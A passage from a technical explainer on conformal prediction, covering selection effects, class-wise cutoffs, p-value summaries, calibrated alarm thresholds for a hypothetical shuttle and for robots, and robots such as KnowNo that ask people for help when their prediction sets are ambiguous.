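This is a problem for an alarm, because the 95% now applies to all the frames that passed the first test, including those whose sets grew when they were rebuilt. If the shuttle drives on only when the rebuilt set is still a singleton, it has selected a second time, and the guarantee doesn't cover that smaller group.

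The method in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) lets the user define in advance which sets count as informative, for example those with at most two labels out of three. It makes the sets slightly larger than usual and reports only those that are still informative. It keeps the false coverage rate, the expected share of misses among the reported sets, at or below α.

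That guarantee suits a laboratory that screens thousands of compounds at once better than it suits a vehicle. Jin and Ren note that with a single new case, the false coverage rate is the probability that the case is selected and its prediction set is wrong. Ordinary conformal sets already keep this probability below α, so the guarantee adds nothing for a shuttle that judges one frame at a time.

### Choosing the smallest of several sets

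A team with several networks might compute a prediction set from each and use the smallest. Each set may be valid by itself, but picking the smallest favours sets that are small because they omit the true answer.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) shows that choosing the smallest of several conformal sets can reduce coverage to zero. In an artificial example with 20 predictors, one predictor, picked at random for each input, outputs an empty set and the other 19 output every label. Each predictor misses one time in 20, so each has 95% coverage, but the smallest set is always empty. Independent predictors also lose coverage. If each of five independently outputs an empty set 5% of the time and every label otherwise, the smallest set misses about 23% of the time.

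The simple correction is to divide the target error rate by the number of predictors. With five predictors and a 5% target, each is calibrated at 1%. Hegazy and colleagues propose a less strict alternative that picks a set at random, favoring small ones, and limits how far each predictor's chance of being picked can rise above a preset value. If that chance can at most double, the error rate can at most double too, so calibrating each predictor at 2.5% is enough. With that limit and equal preset chances, the procedure never picks from the larger half of the sets. Another option is to take a majority vote on each label, which Angelopoulos and colleagues prove gives coverage of at least $1-2\alpha$.

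### Why no method can cover every input

Coverage at every individual input would solve most of these problems. If the set had a 95% chance of containing the truth for every frame, selecting frames by their appearance couldn't lower the coverage. Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee such coverage without assumptions about the data. Lei and Wasserman proved this too, and Barber and colleagues later extended the result.

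The theorem applies when no exact input ever recurs, which is effectively true of camera frames. If a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input for every possible distribution of the data, it must include *each* candidate answer with a probability of at least 95% at every input. For the shuttle, this means an average of at least 4.75 labels out of five on every frame. Returning all five labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise achieves this minimum. If the answer is a number, the interval must be infinitely long at least 95% of the time.

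Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, which works as follows on the shuttle:

1. Pick any frame and any label, however absurd, such as a photograph of an empty road and the label "cyclist".
2. Imagine a second world that is almost identical to the real one, except that one time in a billion the shuttle meets exactly this photograph, and the true label is "cyclist".
3. The guarantee has to hold in that world too, so there the method must include "cyclist" for this photograph at least 95% of the time.
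4. A calibration set of 1,000 frames would contain the photograph with a probability of at most one in a million. Otherwise, the data look the same in both worlds, and the method can't tell which one it is in.
5. In the real world, it must therefore also include "cyclist" at least 95% of the time, less one in a million. Making the photograph rarer still removes even that small difference.

The result holds for every distribution of this kind, so a method that guarantees coverage at every input for *all* distributions must be uninformative even on well-behaved ones.

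A weaker goal is coverage within every group of inputs that makes up at least a share δ of the data. The inequality for singletons shows that running the ordinary method at an error rate of αδ achieves this. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group containing at least a tenth of the frames, the engineers would use an error rate of 0.5%. This needs at least 199 calibration frames and makes all the sets larger. For numerical answers, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assuming something about the distribution.

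### Separate cutoffs for groups and classes

Guarantees for groups chosen in advance are much easier to obtain. The engineers divide the calibration frames into groups, such as day and night, compute a cutoff for each, and use the one that matches the new frame. The frames within each group are still exchangeable, so the original proof applies. If ordinary calibration gave 99% coverage by day and 79% by night, separate cutoffs would give at least 95% on average in each group, with larger sets at night.

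Setting a separate cutoff for each group leaves less data to calibrate each one. If 200 of 1,000 calibration frames were taken at night, the night cutoff's actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for a cutoff based on all 1,000. Also splitting by weather and stretch of road would soon leave some groups with only a handful of frames.

The same approach works for classes. The shuttle doesn't know the class of a new frame, so it checks each candidate label against a separate cutoff, computed from the calibration frames that truly have that label. For example, "pedestrian" enters the set if its score is at or below the cutoff for pedestrians. With α at 5%, at most 5% of pedestrian frames would then get a set without "pedestrian". This is more useful for the shuttle than overall coverage, because correctly labelled frames of empty road can't compensate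 for missed pedestrians.

A 5% error rate now requires at least 19 calibration examples for each class. With only 12 frames of debris, the cutoff for "debris" would be infinite, and every prediction set would include that label. The only possible single-label set would be {debris}, so a shuttle that drives on only when the set has one label would rarely drive on.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, measured this trade-off on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species, most of them rare. They targeted 90% overall coverage.

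| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| Score adjusted for how common each species is | 2.57 | 180 |
| A separate cutoff for each species | 780 | 0 |

With a single cutoff, the sets contain fewer than two species on average, but for 39% of the species they leave out the true answer at least half the time. This barely affects overall coverage because few of the photographs show those species. Separate cutoffs solve the coverage problem, but they produce sets of 780 candidates, which is too many for anyone to check. On iNaturalist-2018, which has 8,142 classes, the average set with separate cutoffs contained 7,430.

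The method in the middle row divides the network's probability for each species by that species' share of the training data, so rare species need less probability to enter the set. It keeps the overall coverage guarantee but has no guarantee for any particular species. Ding and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the common cutoff and each species' own. Moving 1% of the weight to the common cutoff reduced the average set from 780 species to 7.6. The proven overall coverage with the weighted average is only $1-2\alpha$, but the measured coverage stayed close to $1-\alpha$.

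Debris is the shuttle's rare class. If it appears in one frame in 500, a single cutoff could miss it every time and lower coverage by only 0.2 percentage points. With only five classes, the remedy is practical, since the team can place objects on the road and photograph them until "debris" has enough calibration frames. The staged frames would have to closely resemble real debris for the guarantee to apply.

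### Size as a measure of uncertainty

Even with good coverage in every class, set size is a coarse measure. A problem with $K$ classes allows at most $K+1$ set sizes, so the shuttle has only six. Two frames with the same set may differ greatly in how close the next label came to being included.

Set size also depends on the error rate, which the engineers chose for other reasons. Chau and colleagues ranked test images by set size, removed the most uncertain first, and recorded the network's accuracy on the rest, averaged over removing from none to 90% of the images. No single error rate gave the best ranking on both Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs, and ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes. On Caltech-101, average accuracy was 96.0% with sets built at a 1% error rate and 91.4% at 10%. On ImageNetV2, it was 82.9% at 1% and 87.1% at 10%.

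Uncertainty about a label can come from the world (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the model (epistemic uncertainty). One annotator may label someone pushing a bicycle across the road a pedestrian and another may label them a cyclist, and no amount of training data will settle the matter. The model may be uncertain about a mobility scooter only because its training data included so few, which more data would fix. Both kinds of uncertainty can produce the same set, {pedestrian, cyclist}.

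*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for the first effect. Even when the probabilities are known perfectly, the average size of the best possible set is tied to the conditional entropy of the answer, which measures how unpredictable the answer remains once the input is known. A perfect model would therefore still output large sets for ambiguous scenes. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, relate changes in size to information. If an extra input, such as a second sensor, makes the sets smaller, the reduction lies between two generalised measures of the information gained, apart from errors from the model and limited calibration data. In their experiments, this reduction could rank inputs differently from mutual information, the standard measure. These results justify using average size to compare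 systems or sensors, but they don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty on a single frame.

In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) compared set size with the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each of its weights instead of a single value. Astronomers often disagree about the type of a radio galaxy, so the team calibrated the prediction sets with labels drawn at random from the annotators' opinions. Set size and entropy were weakly correlated, which the team interpreted as a sign that they capture different aspects of uncertainty. The comparison can't establish which is the better warning, and some of the disagreement may arise because the two measures came from different models.

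Isolating the model's own uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, takes a different calculation. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, connect it to the difference in size between split conformal sets and those from the older full method, which retrains the model with each candidate label. Retraining with the extra calibration examples makes the model more accurate and the sets smaller. But adding the new input with a candidate label also pulls the model towards that label, which makes the sets larger. A model that is easily pulled towards any label has high epistemic uncertainty about that input. Estimating this pull directly performed about as well as the best existing measures in many of their tests, but it requires more computation than the shuttle's five comparisons per frame.

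### Using the whole profile of p-values

A cheaper way to get more detail is to stop fixing the error rate. For each candidate label, the shuttle can compute a conformal p-value, which compares that label's score with the calibration scores:

$$p(y)=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at or above } s(x,y)}{n+1}.$$

A label belongs to the prediction set when its p-value is greater than the error rate α, so the five p-values determine the set at every α. They aren't probabilities of the labels and don't have to add up to one.

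Older summaries of this profile include credibility, confidence and fuzziness. Credibility is the largest p-value, and the set is empty if credibility is at most α. The second-largest p-value is the lowest error rate at which the set has at most one label, and confidence is one minus that value. Fuzziness is the sum of all the p-values except the largest. Chau and colleagues show that these and related summaries amount to averaging a penalty for set size over all error rates. One of them averages the base-2 logarithm of the size, counting an empty set as a singleton.

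The table gives these summaries for frames A, B and C from the hand calculation, using the same nine calibration scores.

| Frame | p-values | Confidence | Credibility | Fuzziness | Average log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

At a 20% error rate, frame C had an empty set. C is the most uncertain of the three frames by both fuzziness and average log size. But confidence is higher for C than for B, because no label fits C well and so the runner-up also has a low p-value. C's low credibility shows this poor fit, so confidence should never be used without credibility. Confidence is also limited by the number of calibration frames, $n$. No p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$, so with 99 calibration frames confidence can't exceed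 99%, however good the network is.

Chau and colleagues tested these summaries in the same removal experiment on four image collections. Average log size beat the best of the three fixed-error-rate set sizes on all four, by 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points of average accuracy. Compared with the best plain summary of the network's probabilities, it was 1.2 points ahead on ImageNetV2, 0.14 points ahead on Caltech-101, and about level on a third collection. On the fourth, it was slightly behind the network's top confidence. These results used the threshold score. With APS, RAPS and another related score, top confidence beat all the profile summaries in all seven test conditions.

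The full profile contains information that set size leaves out, but it doesn't reliably improve on the network's own outputs. With the threshold score, a label's p-value is its softmax probability converted to a rank. If the network is confident that the road is clear even though the deer is in view, every summary in the table will therefore also indicate low uncertainty.

For numerical answers, the profile does not help. Chau and colleagues prove that with the usual regression scores, under mild conditions, such summaries are the same for every input. For example, suppose a distance estimate is scored by its absolute residual. As the candidate distance moves away from the estimate, its score rises from zero without limit, so its p-value passes through every possible level from 1 down to $1/(n+1)$, both at noon and in fog. The number of metres the candidate has to move before the p-value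 drops can differ between inputs, so a distance alarm has to use the width of the interval, with a score that lets the width vary.

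## Setting an alarm threshold with a bounded error rate

Coverage limits how often the sets miss the true label, but not how often an alarm is false. In the earlier example with 1,000 frames, all 50 misses fell among the 800 singletons. If the shuttle stops for the other 200 frames, all 200 stops could be false alarms on an empty road, and it wouldn't stop for any of the 50 wrong labels.

The engineers can bound the alarm's errors directly by applying the ranking argument to the alarm instead of the label. They need a risk score, a number that is higher when the situation looks more dangerous. The score can be interval width, fuzziness, the output of a separate model trained to predict failures, or set size, if an empty set counts as larger than a full one. They also need recorded runs with known outcomes. For the shuttle, a run is one lap of the loop, and a failure is a lap on which the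 safety driver had to take over. We assume for now that each lap has a single risk score.

### Calibrating on normal runs or on failures

To limit false alarms, the engineers collect $n$ normal laps and sort their scores. They sound the alarm when a new lap's score is above the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as before. With 99 normal laps and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest score, and a new normal lap has a 5% chance of exceeding it.

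To limit missed alarms, they collect $m$ failures instead and sort their scores. The alarm goes off when a new score is at or above the $j$-th lowest, where $j$ is $\alpha(m+1)$, rounded down. With 99 failures and a 5% limit, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The alarm misses a new failure only if its score is among the five lowest of all 100 failures, including the new one, which again has a 5% chance of happening.

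Luo, Zhao and colleagues developed the second procedure for robots and driver warnings in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021). Their stated bound adds $1/(m+1)$ to the chosen limit, which gives 6% in this example, but counting the ranks gives exactly 5% if no scores tie. The new failure must be exchangeable with the recorded ones. The share of failures in the data doesn't matter, so a team can deliberately collect more of them, as long as they resemble the failures that occur in use.

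Failures are hard to collect, but the method needs few of them. A 5% limit on missed failures requires at least 19. With fewer, $j$ is zero and the alarm must always go off. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning system that uses only the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least $1-(m+1)\alpha$. With nine failures and a 5% limit, at least half of all safe cases would trigger an alarm. They found that about $1.5/\alpha-1$ failures were enough in practice, or 29 for a 5% limit.

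Twenty-nine failures are far too few to certify a particular alarm. An alarm that misses 5% of failures would catch 30 out of 30 about a fifth of the time. The conformal limit holds with so little data because, like coverage, it is an average over calibration sets. The shuttle's own alarm may therefore miss more than 5% of failures.

The limit also applies to one new case at a time. Luo and colleagues point out that this suits an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision. It is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, because one cause, such as a snowstorm, could make many alarms fail together.

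The method was tested on recorded driving from two public datasets. A network predicted where nearby road users would go, and the alarm used their predicted distance to the car. With about 50 to 70 dangerous examples for calibration, the missed-alarm rate stayed within the proven bound in 100 random splits of each dataset. The false-alarm rate on one dataset, nuScenes, was well below 1%.

In a harder test on robotic grasping, with a 5% limit on missed alarms, the alarm missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With a 10% limit, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. When the researchers replaced the risk score with random noise, the alarm stayed within both limits, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

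The grasping results show why one threshold can't generally keep both false alarms and missed alarms at 5%. The false-alarm limit sets the lowest acceptable threshold, and the missed-alarm limit sets the highest. If the 95th smallest score among 99 normal laps is 0.60 and the fifth smallest among 99 failures is 0.40, a threshold of 0.40 would give too many false alarms and one of 0.60 would miss too many failures. More calibration data would make these two estimates more precise, but meeting both limits would require a score that better separates failures from normal laps.

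The engineers could use both thresholds. The shuttle would drive normally below 0.40, slow down from 0.40 to 0.60, and stop above 0.60. At most 5% of failures would get no response, and at most 5% of normal laps would end in an unnecessary stop. Neither threshold would limit the number of laps on which the shuttle only slows down.

### How many alarms are real

Even an alarm that meets both limits can be wrong nearly every time it goes off. Suppose one lap in 1,000 is a failure and both error rates are 5%. In 100,000 laps, the engineers would expect these numbers:

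| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 failures | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 normal laps | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or about 2%. With failure rate $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and missed-alarm rate $m$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r(1-m)}{r(1-m)+(1-r)f}.$$

The alarm is still very informative. When it sounds, the chance of a failure rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 54, and when it doesn't, the chance falls to about one in 19,000. But an operator who answers 50 false alarms for each real one may stop taking them seriously. For about half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, and calibrating the threshold to that rate takes at least 999 normal laps.

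### One score for a whole run

The shuttle doesn't make one decision per lap. It checks every frame, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. If the engineers calibrate a 5% false-alarm rate per frame and the frames are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 frames is

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%.$$

At ten frames a second, that takes ten seconds. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-frame rate alone. Dividing the 5% among all the frames would be safe but impractical, because a ten-minute lap has 6,000 frames and the engineers would need about 120,000 calibration frames to set such a strict limit for each one.

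The better solution is to calibrate on whole laps. A lap triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so the engineers record the highest score from each normal lap and set the threshold at the usual rank among those scores. With a 5% limit, at most 5% of new normal laps will have any false alarms. Frames within a lap can depend on each other in any way, because only the laps have to be exchangeable.

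This uses up data quickly, since 6,000 frames now supply one calibration score. The limit also applies only to laps like the recorded ones, because a longer lap has more chances to reach a high score. Even with a 5% limit, a shuttle that drives 40 laps a day can still give two false alarms a day.

Set size works poorly here because nearly every normal lap of 6,000 frames is likely to contain at least one set of the largest possible size. The threshold would then equal that size, and no score could exceed it. A finer score, such as fuzziness averaged over the last second, can still exceed its threshold and raise an alarm.

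Timing also matters for missed alarms, because a warning after the collision is useless. The engineers can calibrate on the highest score from each failed lap, up to the last moment when braking would have helped.

### An abort signal for test pilots

A monitor for flight testing also needs to give advance warning. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres to learn an aircraft's exact characteristics, which nobody knows beforehand. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a signal for the pilot to abort 0.25 seconds before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit.

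They used a simulated aircraft whose characteristics varied at random within a known range. In each run, the simulated pilot applied the rudder in one direction for a second and then in the other for a second. A run became unsafe if sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It takes the three latest sets of readings, spaced 0.05 seconds apart, and predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead.
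2. It measures how close that predicted state is to the nearest example from an unsafe run and to the nearest from a safe run.
3. It ranks the difference among the corresponding values from 50 unsafe runs, each taken 0.25 seconds before the limit was reached.
4. It shows the pilot the resulting conformal p-value and sounds the alarm if this is at or above the chosen missed-alarm limit.

The reference cases are failures, so a small p-value here means that the flight looks unlike them and is probably safe. The cutoff includes the full finite-sample correction. With 50 unsafe runs and a 5% limit on the miss rate, the alarm misses a new unsafe run only if that run ranks among the two least alarming of all 51, which has a 3.9% chance of happening.

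Feldman and colleagues built the monitor from ten separate datasets and tested it on 500 simulated flights. The average share of missed alarms stayed below the limit across the range of limits they tried. The prediction step helped, since safe flights triggered more alarms when the monitor compared raw readings. A simpler score, the predicted sideways acceleration itself, did better still. The nearest-example method is meant for cases where no such formula for danger exists.

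The missed-alarm limit holds for a real aircraft only if that aircraft behaves like a random draw from the simulated range. A quarter of a second is about how long a person takes to react to a simple signal, so a usable system would probably need to predict further ahead.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A single threshold based on each run's highest score depends on the most difficult part of the run. Suppose the shuttle passes a busy crossing on every lap and its risk score there normally rises to 0.8. With a threshold above 0.8, a score of 0.5 on an empty stretch would not trigger an alarm, even though scores there never exceed 0.1 on normal laps.

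Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant threshold with a band that follows the normal course of a run. Robotics researchers mostly use a version that Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini published in 2021. It works like this:

1. Divide the normal runs into two groups, A and B.
2. From group A, compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a typical spread $\sigma_t$.
3. For each run in group B, find its largest excess over the average, measured in units of the spread: $D=\max_t (S_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$, where $S_t$ is the run's score at time $t$.
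4. Let $h$ be the $k$-th smallest of these values, with the usual $k$ for the number of runs in group B.
5. During a new run, sound the alarm whenever $S_t>\mu_t+h\sigma_t$.

We again compute one number for each run in group B, so the ranking argument limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Suppose $h$ is 2.5, so the threshold is the average plus 2.5 times the spread. If the average is 0.60 and the spread is 0.10 at the crossing, the threshold there is 0.85. On the empty stretch, where the average is 0.05 and the spread is 0.02, the threshold is 0.10, so a score of 0.5 now triggers the alarm.

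The band relies on every run reaching the same stage at the same time. If the shuttle waits a minute for a delivery van, it will reach the crossing when the band is set for an empty road. Indexing the band by position on the loop would avoid this. Splitting the data also leaves fewer runs to set $h$, and a 5% limit needs at least 19 runs in group B alone.

### Failure detectors for robots

Robotics researchers now use both kinds of threshold to monitor learned policies, networks that turn camera images into movements. Most calibrate on successful runs, because failures are scarce and varied. This calibration limits false alarms, but researchers have to test the detector to find out how many failures it catches.

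Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, monitored four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot with synthetic tissue. Their detector learns how the camera view normally changes after the robot moves, and it gives a high score when the view changes unexpectedly. They calibrated the detector for each task on 19 successful runs with a 5% limit on false alarms, which sets the threshold at the highest score from any of those runs.

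With a camera on the robot's wrist, the detector gave false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs and caught 306 of 320 failures, on average just under a second after they began. With a fixed camera, it gave no false alarms but caught only 46% of failures. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit with both cameras.

The wrist camera's 96% catch rate may also be optimistic. The detector caught 99% of the 230 failures that the researchers induced, for example by forcing the gripper open, but only 88% of the 90 that arose naturally. Even at the overall rates, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real in a setting where one run in 1,000 fails.

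The largest of 19 scores is a valid threshold, but the false-alarm rate it produces can vary. If the runs are independent, the true false-alarm rate for a given task has a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. Across four training runs of the detector, the measured rate with the wrist camera averaged 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

Many detectors omit the finite-sample correction, which matters when there are few normal runs. Suppose the engineers have 20 normal laps and want a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With the correction, they set the threshold at the 20th-lowest score, and the chance of a false alarm on a new normal lap is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. Without it, they use the plain 95% quantile, which is the 19th-lowest score, and the chance is 2 in 21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 laps, the plain quantile gives 5.1%, so the correction hardly matters.

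In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) set a band from a few tens of demonstrations using an uncorrected quantile, so they call the band's level approximate. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also describe uncorrected quantiles.

| Work | Calibration runs | Threshold | Error limit |
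|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | 50 unsafe | Constant | Missed alarms, with finite-sample correction |
| Huang and colleagues | 19 successful per task | Constant | False alarms, with finite-sample correction |
| *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* | Run maxima for each task | Constant | False alarms, approximate |
| Rolland and colleagues | A few tens, successful | Time-varying | False alarms, approximate |
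| Park and colleagues | Successful runs from known tasks | Time-varying | False alarms, approximate |

Some published work uses α more as a tuning parameter than as an error limit. Rolland and colleagues average their main results over α values from 0.80 to 0.95, which nominally allow a false alarm in most normal runs. At α = 0.05, between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps triggered an alarm, and at α = 0.99, between 10% and 15% did. These rates are per time step, so they can't confirm a limit that applies to whole runs.

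The evidence on whether bands beat constant thresholds is mixed. Park and colleagues compared them using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. For one robot policy, a band scored 89% on both familiar and new tasks, while a constant conformal threshold scored 73% on familiar tasks and 70% on new ones. For another policy, the two scores were almost equal. In the surgical study, switching to a band removed the wrist camera's two false alarms but lowered its catch rate from 96% to 88%.

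### Tasks outside the calibration data

General-purpose robots often get tasks that were not used for calibration. Successful runs on a new task may score higher than those on the calibration tasks, and the false-alarm limit then no longer applies. *SAFE* (2025) and *FailureSpot* (2026) both set their bands on tasks seen during development. *SAFE* tests its bands on other tasks and acknowledges that the scores there may come from a different distribution.

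Park and colleagues say that exchangeability holds only approximately in this setting. On one simulated benchmark, their detector's balanced accuracy fell from 85% on familiar tasks to 83% on new ones. On another, it fell from 86% to 71%. A version of the *SAFE* detector that they tested on a real robot handling cubes fell from 99% to 80%. Balanced accuracy combines both kinds of error, so we can't tell from these figures whether false alarms exceeded their limit, or by how much.

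Small changes to a familiar task can also make a detector less reliable. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter and reworded instructions in some of the runs used to train and calibrate a failure detector, then tested it on a real robot with new objects, tasks and lighting. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over nine values of α. For one policy, adding the altered runs to the calibration data alone raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, and adding them to training as well raised it to 0.54.

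An alarm that went off on every run would have scored 0.73 on the same test, because more than half of the runs failed. For a second policy, the full method scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77. The altered runs also don't restore the false-alarm limit by themselves, because a threshold calibrated on a mixture of ordinary and altered runs guarantees the limit only for new runs drawn from the same mixture.

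## Handing the decision to a person

An alarm can make the shuttle slow down or stop, but it doesn't determine whether the shuttle may drive on. If a remote operator makes that decision, the engineers need to specify when to consult the operator and what answers to offer. They can have the shuttle send a query when the prediction set contains more than one label, with those labels as the possible answers.

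### KnowNo, a robot that asks

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this rule to robots that follow written instructions. Their system, KnowNo, ran on language models that are now several generations old, but later systems still build on its design. In their leading example, someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo works like this:

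1. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and proposes four different actions, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then gets a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and KnowNo reads off its probability for each letter. The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, and single letters avoid that problem.
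3. The options that pass the cutoff for the threshold score form the prediction set.
4. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right option from the set, or halts the robot if it isn't there. If the right option is E, the person supplies the missing action.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios with known answers, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. For an 85% target, they also lowered the allowed error rate from 15% to about 11%, which gave them 99% confidence of meeting the target with this particular calibration set.

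The coverage guarantee now extends to the task. If the set contains the right option, the robot either carries it out or asks a person to choose. Assuming the person chooses correctly, the robot can fail only when the set omits the right option, which happens in at most 15% of scenarios. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) points out that this bounds the risk without any check on individual actions. Such a check would be impossible here because the robot cannot verify which bowl the user meant.

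KnowNo's guarantee limits the total rate of failures, but not the share of them that are harmful. If a set of three options omits the right one, the person halts the robot before anything is damaged. But if the set contains only one option and it is wrong, the robot acts without asking and puts the metal bowl in the microwave.

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so KnowNo treats the whole task as one calibration example, as the lap alarm did with a whole lap. The task's score is one minus the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step. If those probabilities were 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70, the score is 0.65. At every step, the robot applies the cutoff calculated from these task scores. A task's worst step passes the cutoff exactly when all its steps do, so at least the target share of tasks have the right option in every set. However,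 the hardest steps determine the cutoff, so the sets at easy steps are larger than they would otherwise need to be.

In the multi-step test, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were given to the language model. With a 75% target, 74% of 50 tasks succeeded, compared with 38% without help. The robot asked for help on 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. Some of these requests were unavoidable because they depended on preferences that the researchers had withheld from the model.

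A second test used a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with an 85% target. The chosen plan was right in 87% of cases, but only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and not its execution. The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content. They checked its plans without running them on the robot. The chosen plan was still right in 87% of cases, but the model needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A worse model therefore makes more work for the person but leaves the planning success rate unchanged, as long as the person keeps answering.

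### When the helper makes mistakes

Ren and colleagues assume that the person always answers correctly. If not, the wrong answers add to the errors that α allows:

$$P(\text{failure})\le \alpha+P(\text{the robot asks and the answer is wrong}).$$

Suppose the prediction sets have an error rate α of 5%, the system asks a person one question in 60% of tasks, and the person answers 5% of those questions wrongly. Wrong answers add up to 3 percentage points (60% × 5%), which raises the limit on failures from 5% to 8%. Lowering α reduces errors from the prediction sets but makes the system ask more questions, so beyond some point a stricter target can make the whole system less reliable.

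People may also have no useful answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) studies robots that ask why an attempt went wrong. Its scripted helper names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot in the previous example had such a helper, and an unhelpful reply also meant failure, the limit would be 17%.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the assumption by calibrating the robot and its helper together. They train a predictor to estimate how far the robot's next movement would be from an expert's, and use this estimate instead of a prediction set. The robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. For each candidate threshold, they run complete calibration tasks, with the helper taking over whenever the robot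 asks, and count the failures. A threshold qualifies if so few failures would be very unlikely when the true failure rate equals the allowed limit. They choose the qualifying threshold with the fewest requests for help.

Suppose the engineers want at most 10% of tasks to fail and run 100 calibration tasks. If the true failure rate were 10%, four or fewer failures would occur only 2.4% of the time, so a single threshold with four failures qualifies at the 5% level. With ten candidate thresholds, each is tested at the 0.5% level and can have at most two failures to qualify. These counts include failures caused by the helper's mistakes. The guarantee assumes that the helper performs as well in use as in the calibration runs, but an operator may perform worse at the end of a long shift.

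Liu and colleagues tested three robot models on four groups of simulated tasks, with another trained policy as the helper. They met the target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task group and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. The robots asked for help on 14% to 66% of steps. For one model, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking just as often but at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right time. But on the longest tasks, the same model asked for help on 66% of steps and completed only 43% of tasks, up from 34% without help.

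### Fewer questions, and different ones

A robot may understand an instruction and still be unable to carry it out. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, account for this case with a "none of the above" option. Their system samples ten possible movements from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. The distinct outcomes are the other options that the prediction set can contain. If the set contains only one outcome, the robot acts, and if it contains several options, the robot asks what the user wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take the controls, and the system uses the correction in later training.

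The quality of the probabilities strongly affected how often the robot asked. When the vision-language model reasoned step by step before rating the options, the robot asked about nearly every instruction. Yuan and colleagues instead had the model first list what the user might mean, such as left or right for "my dominant-hand side". The model then rated the options under each meaning, and the system combined the ratings. This reached the 85% target with fewer questions. They calibrated on 80 pairs of scenes and instructions and tested on 40, so the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about six percentage points even if the true coverage is exactly 85%.

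People intervened on 6% of steps in a cup-placing task and 5% in a precise insertion task. A system that asked for help whenever several copies of the policy disagreed needed intervention on 16% and 26% of steps. People who watched constantly and stepped in when they saw fit intervened on 10% and 6%. The comparison counts each question as a single step, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering a robot arm.

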